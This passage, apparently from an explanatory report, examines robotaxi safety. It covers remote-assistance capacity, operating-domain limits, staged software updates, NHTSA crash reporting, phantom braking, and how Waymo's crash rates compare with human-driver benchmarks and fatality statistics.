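A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a system can fail. If 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, they can handle 40 requests a minute. A fleet of 500 cars that each need help once an hour makes only about eight. But if dark traffic signals make each car ask for help after every five minutes of driving, the staff can still release only 40 cars a minute, so only 40 × 5 = 200 cars are moving at any time. The other 300 are stopped in the street, each for about seven and a half minutes per request.

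In this example, queues start to grow once each car requests help more than once every 12.5 minutes. Below that rate, the service seems to have plenty of spare capacity. Tests of one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem, because it depends on how many cars request help at the same time.

This can happen without any car receiving an OOD input. The outage made a familiar but uncommon situation much more common, as the move to a rainy city did for the pedestrian detector. The number of remote staff was based on the assumption that cars would need help at different times, and that assumption failed. It is least likely to hold in a large emergency, because a storm, an earthquake or a power failure affects many cars at once.

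Waymo could employ more remote staff, or let its cars cross dark junctions more often without asking. The extra staff would be idle on most days. Fewer questions would shorten the queue but also remove a check on the cars' mistakes. The right number of questions depends on how often remote staff make better decisions than the software, and the Austin bus incident shows that they sometimes make worse ones.

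### Operating limits, stopping and updates

Narrowing the operational design domain is the fastest safeguard, because a company can do it before it understands why its software failed. Waymo imposed its flood restrictions on the day of the San Antonio accident. This works best when the hazard's location is predictable. Waymo can put planned construction on its maps and use weather forecasts to avoid likely floods, but it cannot map a traffic break that the police start a minute before a car arrives.

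Regulators can also control a robotaxi fleet's operational design domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that California's DMV approved a wider domain for the company on 21 November 2025. Less than a year later, the DMV narrowed it by barring the cars from freeways. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

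An operating limit can shift risk elsewhere as well as reduce it. A robotaxi banned from freeways must make some trips on longer routes through city streets, where it meets more pedestrians and cyclists. The ban protects freeway workers, but its effect on total injuries depends on how the cars perform on city streets.

Stopping when in doubt has a similar limitation. It was the right response to a school bus and would have been right for the flood. But a car stopped in a fast freeway lane can cause a rear-end collision, and during the power failure stopped cars obstructed streets in a city already short of working signals. A car therefore needs a safe place to stop, and it has to recognise one in the same unusual conditions that made it stop.

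Software updates can reach the whole fleet quickly. Waymo installed the school-bus fix in 12 days and the construction-zone fix in about two weeks. But an update can spread a new defect just as fast, as the August 2025 release did when it changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo released the school-bus fix in stages, which lets engineers notice some problems before every car has the new software.

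A staged release can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose that new software wrongly passes one stopped bus in 500, and that the first group of updated cars meets 200 stopped buses. The probability of seeing no violation is

(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

so the defect would probably reach the rest of the fleet. Replaying the software on thousands of recorded bus encounters would give engineers a much better chance of finding it, provided that the recordings resemble the encounters in which the new software fails.

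## Crash statistics and what they can show

Recall filings describe failures that somebody has already recognised as a defect, while crash statistics include collisions whatever their cause. Researchers have used these statistics to argue that other drivers run into robotaxis that brake for objects that are not there, but also that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance. Both arguments rely on crash reports that the companies write themselves.

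### What companies must report

Most of the US data comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order. Under the version in force since 16 June 2025, NHTSA requires a report within five days if a crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It also covers a car that touched nothing but may have contributed to somebody else's collision, for example by braking.

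Companies that run automated driving systems must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and they must report less serious crashes once a month. They have to report a less serious crash only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself. The order originally covered any physical contact. Companies no longer have to report a crash in which another driver lightly bumps a robotaxi from behind, so the share of reported crashes in which a robotaxi is struck from behind could fall even if the cars don't change.

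The order doesn't require companies to report unnecessary braking that causes no collision, or how far their cars have driven. For driver assistance, it covers only the more serious crashes. Companies may claim confidentiality for the crash narrative and the software version.

The crash reports need a lot of work before anyone can use them, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) show in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The researchers read the narratives for Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Nearly all contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some completely. For each crash, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known name.

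| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads, with automation on and a usable narrative | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes of driverless cars | 105 |

Counting reports instead of incidents overstates the number of crashes by more than 70%. Narrowing the count from 736 to 159 matters even more, because most human drivers never report a scratched bumper.

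### Struck from behind

In *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, Cummings and Bauchwitz studied over 200 crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars in California from December 2021 to November 2023. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reported their main findings in *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). In nearly half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. About half involved a car that detected a non-existent object, nearly a third involved unexpected actions by other vehicles, and only 10% resulted from a failure to detect an object.

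The first two figures are so similar that they probably describe mostly the same crashes. If so, the researchers inferred many of the false detections from abrupt stops with no apparent reason. That inference is correct only if the car was braking, had no real hazard to brake for, and braked because its software detected an object that wasn't there.

In 429 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, or 58%, the automated car was stationary just before the impact. Some of these cars were probably waiting at a red light, while others may have braked hard a moment earlier. A car that brakes hard may have a good reason that the driver behind cannot see, such as a child stepping off the kerb.

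A car can also brake unnecessarily for a real object. The Cruise car that stopped mid-turn in June 2022 had correctly detected an oncoming car but wrongly predicted its path. Such prediction errors may be common. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, classified the reasons for disengagements, in which a test car leaves automated mode or its human driver takes over. Among California reports from 2022 and 2023 with a known cause, prediction accounted for 24%, planning for 21% and perception for 17%.

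Disengagements are not crashes, and human drivers started 86% of them, sometimes only as a precaution. The companies wrote distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports, so the categories show which function fell short but seldom why. Still, these figures don't support the assumption that a car that brakes unnecessarily has usually detected something that isn't there.

### Phantom braking and inattentive followers

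Owner complaints are separate evidence that cars do brake for no visible reason. In her IEEE Spectrum essay, Cummings cites a May 2022 letter from NHTSA to Tesla that mentioned 758 complaints of phantom braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars. She also cites a later report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt of 1,500 complaints of braking problems with Teslas. An owner can complain about phantom braking without having had a collision, so a careless driver behind the car cannot explain most such complaints.

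The complaints do not show how often the problem occurs, because nobody knows how many drivers experienced it without complaining, or how many complained after reading about it. They also concern driver assistance in privately owned cars, whose sensors and software differ from those of the Californian robotaxis. Cummings wrote in 2023 that the cause was "still a mystery".

Land Line reported in March 2025 that NHTSA was investigating Zoox robotaxis that had braked suddenly and unexpectedly, leading to rear-end collisions. This supports the claim that robotaxi braking contributed to some rear-end crashes. It doesn't establish how many, or whether the cars had reacted to a false detection, a bad prediction or a cautious rule.

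The rival explanation is that drivers behind robotaxis follow too closely or fail to pay attention. Teoh and colleagues judged the automated car to be the likely main contributor in only 13% of front-to-rear crashes that people might have reported to the police, including those in which the automated car hit the vehicle ahead. But they relied on the companies' narratives, and a company may describe its car as "slowing" without mentioning that it had no reason to slow.

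Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* also reviews individual crash reports and finds many in which other people were clearly at fault. In four, an oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane. In another, an SUV cut off a Waymo, then backed into it twice. These cases are good evidence that Waymo's cars are often blameless, but none of the five involves a driver rear-ending a robotaxi that had braked.

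Hard braking and close following can also combine to cause one crash. Suppose two cars travel at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, with the second car one second behind the first. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 7 m/s². If the first car also brakes at 7 m/s², the second needs a gap of

13.4 × 1.5 ≈ 20 metres

but has only 13.4, so it hits the first car. If the first car slows at 2 m/s², the same driver with the same reaction time never comes closer than about 10 metres. Police would normally blame the driver behind in the first case, yet gentler braking would have prevented the collision.

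Investigators would need the car's deceleration, video and list of detected objects from the few seconds before each collision to separate these causes. An object that is on the list but not in the video would be strong evidence of a false detection. To find out whether an unfamiliar input caused it, they would need to replay the recording with the suspicious shadow or reflection removed.

Some of the other crashes in Cummings and Bauchwitz's sample seem unlikely to be out-of-distribution errors. According to Land Line, their paper describes self-driving cars that detected a vehicle backing out of a driveway but hit it without slowing or sounding the horn, and others that hit doors people had just opened after parking. These situations are common in cities, and in the driveway cases the software had detected the other vehicle. A weakness in predicting or planning for ordinary human mistakes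 explains these crashes better than an unfamiliar scene does.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rates. A paper by Waymo's own researchers, accepted by the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers, and regardless of who was at fault, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

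Waymo (2026) has since reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its human benchmark predicts, over more than 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026. By the end of June, the distance had reached 271.3 million miles and Waymo's reported reduction was 95%, based on about 3 such crashes compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. Allowing for chance in the count of 3, but not for uncertainty in the benchmark, the reduction is between roughly 85% and 99%.

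An error in the human benchmark could therefore affect the comparison more than chance does. Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of crashes with any injury are not reported to the police, which multiplies the human rate for those crashes by 1/0.68, or about 1.47.

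Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across each whole urban area and added nothing for crashes that people do not report. The resulting human rates, in injury crashes per million miles, differ widely:

| Human benchmark | All cities studied | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3.77 | 6.71 |
| Teoh and colleagues | 1.49 | 1.27 |

Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 for its own cars, both overall and in San Francisco. By its own benchmark, that is 82% lower than the human rate overall and 90% lower in San Francisco. Against the other benchmark, the reductions would be 55% and 47%. That comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because its 0.67 includes minor injuries that nobody reported to the police. Applying the 32% correction to the lower human rates as well changes the reductions to 69% and 64%. The periods also differ, so these are only rough checks, but the size of Waymo's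 advantage clearly depends on the benchmark.

The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap in San Francisco, because the two benchmarks still differ by a factor of about 3.6 without it. Waymo has a good reason to weight dense, difficult streets more heavily, since a quiet suburb is a poor comparison for a car that drives mostly downtown. But outsiders can trust the 90% figure only if they also trust Waymo's model of how crash risk varies between streets.

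The independent result still strongly favours Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that, in about 50 million miles, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that people might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's mileage was concentrated in Phoenix and San Francisco, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of about 67%.

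The calculation also uses Waymo's mileage figures, which outsiders cannot easily check. However, Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about threefold for the 68% reduction to disappear. Company authorship therefore casts more doubt on the exact size of the benefit than on its existence.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This makes Waymo look better in injury comparisons for a reason unrelated to how well the software drives. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, a measure that depends less on how many people were in the cars.

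Beating the average human driver is also a limited achievement, because that average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a reasonable benchmark but point out that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a fleet "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but police data gives no simple crash rate for such drivers.

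### Shares and rates

Waymo's low crash rate and the large share of robotaxi crashes in which the robotaxi is struck from behind can both be accurate, because the rate is measured against distance driven and the share against all crashes. If a car avoids most other types of crash but is still hit from behind fairly often, rear-end collisions will make up a large share of the few crashes that remain.

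Teoh and colleagues' figures show this directly:

| Struck from behind in a two-vehicle crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of police-reportable crashes | 20% | 11% |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Waymo's share was about twice as high, but its rate was 40% lower. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so these data do not firmly establish a difference, but they are evidence against a much higher rate for Waymo. Cummings wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars have "roughly twice the rate" of rear-end collisions. Land Line makes a similar claim right after giving the share of crashes that were rear-end collisions, so it seems to be comparing shares.

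The same pattern appears in Waymo's larger data set. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes (88 of about 183), but the human benchmark for the same distance is 169. That 48% reduction is the smallest for any crash type Waymo lists. One plausible reason is that software can stop a car from hitting the vehicle ahead but has less control over the driver behind. Phantom braking could also have limited the reduction. Since Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, the 88 should include any front-to-rear injury crashes that phantom braking caused.

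Different definitions of a crash widen the disagreement. Land Line reports that Cummings and Bauchwitz found about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo, 3,000 for Cruise and 4,000 for Zoox. The rate was 224 for the average human driver and nearly 1,400 for drivers who work for services such as Uber. Cummings concluded that Waymo was at best as safe as the ride-service drivers, and four to six times as dangerous as the average driver.

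Teoh and colleagues' data show how such a result can arise. They found 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or about 744 per 100 million miles, before removing those that people would not report. Human drivers in the same places had 406 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, so Waymo looks 83% worse. Removing the minor incidents from the same data lowers Waymo's rate to 128, which makes it look 68% better.

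Land Line notes that the crash rate comparisons in Cummings and Bauchwitz's study were not statistically significant, so Cummings turned to the causes of crashes. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox should also be assessed separately. Only Waymo publishes detailed mileage for its driverless cars, so neither its good record nor Cruise's bad one is evidence about the other companies.

### How many miles without a death

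In the Bloomberg feature *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers that we don't know. The evidence on Waymo supports a firmer answer for crashes in general. His caution is easier to defend for deaths, which are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to produce enough data.

If deaths occur independently, the rule used for stopped school buses applies here too: a fleet that drives n miles without a death has a rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average, the fleet would need

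n = 3.00 / 0.0000000126 ≈ 238 million miles

without a single death. One death raises the requirement, because the fleet must then show that one or fewer would be unlikely at the human rate.

The benchmark also matters here. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 involvements of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car, which is the right method for comparison with every fatal crash that a fleet is involved in.

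| Fatal events in the fleet's record | Miles needed at 1.26 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 377 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 500 million | 286 million |

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. A fleet with the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result, so this was weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human one.

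Waymo's record is no longer free of deaths. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit them. A fatality count leaves out whether the Waymo had braked and, if so, for what. With 271 million miles, Waymo could show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million miles if this were its only fatal crash, but not if there had been a second. It could not yet show a rate below 1.26 in either case.

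Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so Waymo's 3 serious-injury crashes, against an expected 58, are much better evidence than its fatality record. The difference shows that the cars avoid many potentially fatal crashes. A fleet could still have an unusual weakness that rarely causes injuries but is often fatal when it does.

### Whether a good record carries over

A crash rate is an average over the situations that the cars encountered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles on familiar roads and 2 per million miles in unfamiliar scenes. If those scenes make up 0.1% of its driving, its overall rate is

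0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 2 ≈ 0.012

The fleet's overall rate is far below 0.21, the human benchmark Waymo uses for serious crashes, even though the fleet is 200 times as dangerous in unfamiliar scenes as elsewhere. If the company moved to a place where such scenes made up 10% of driving, the overall rate would rise to 0.209, almost equal to the human benchmark.

The original record might not show this. In 271 million miles, the fleet would have driven 271,000 miles in unfamiliar scenes. The expected number of serious crashes there is about 0.54, and the probability of none is 58%. A fleet can therefore have a low average crash rate despite a severe out-of-distribution weakness, if its current routes rarely include unfamiliar scenes.

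Waymo's evidence comes from a limited range of conditions. Its human benchmarks cover surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area, none of which regularly gets heavy snow. Teoh and colleagues excluded interstates and freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened. Of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes, nearly half happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, none on roads with limits above 45 mph, and 2 on wet roads. These counts don't include the distance driven in each condition, so they can't be used to calculate how risky each condition was.

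Freeways have higher speeds and different hazards than city streets, so a crash record from city streets is weak evidence about freeway safety. Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones also would not have appeared in crash rates, because the company reported no collisions there.

Some evidence suggests that Waymo's performance carries over to similar cities. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% above that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark after 21 million miles in Austin, and 87% fewer after 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. A weakness on ordinary streets in either city would probably have shown up by now.

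Serious crashes are rare, so it takes longer to establish whether a fleet has fewer of them. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in Atlanta because it has had none there, but its human benchmark predicts only about 1.9 over the distance it has driven in the city. A fleet that crashed at the benchmark rate would have a 15% chance of having none.

Assessing a fleet's safety in a snowy city would require data from that city and a human benchmark from snowy roads, since people also crash more in snow. If the human rate were 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it was safer. Driving that far over a whole year in the city would not be enough if the cars stayed in the depot whenever it snowed.
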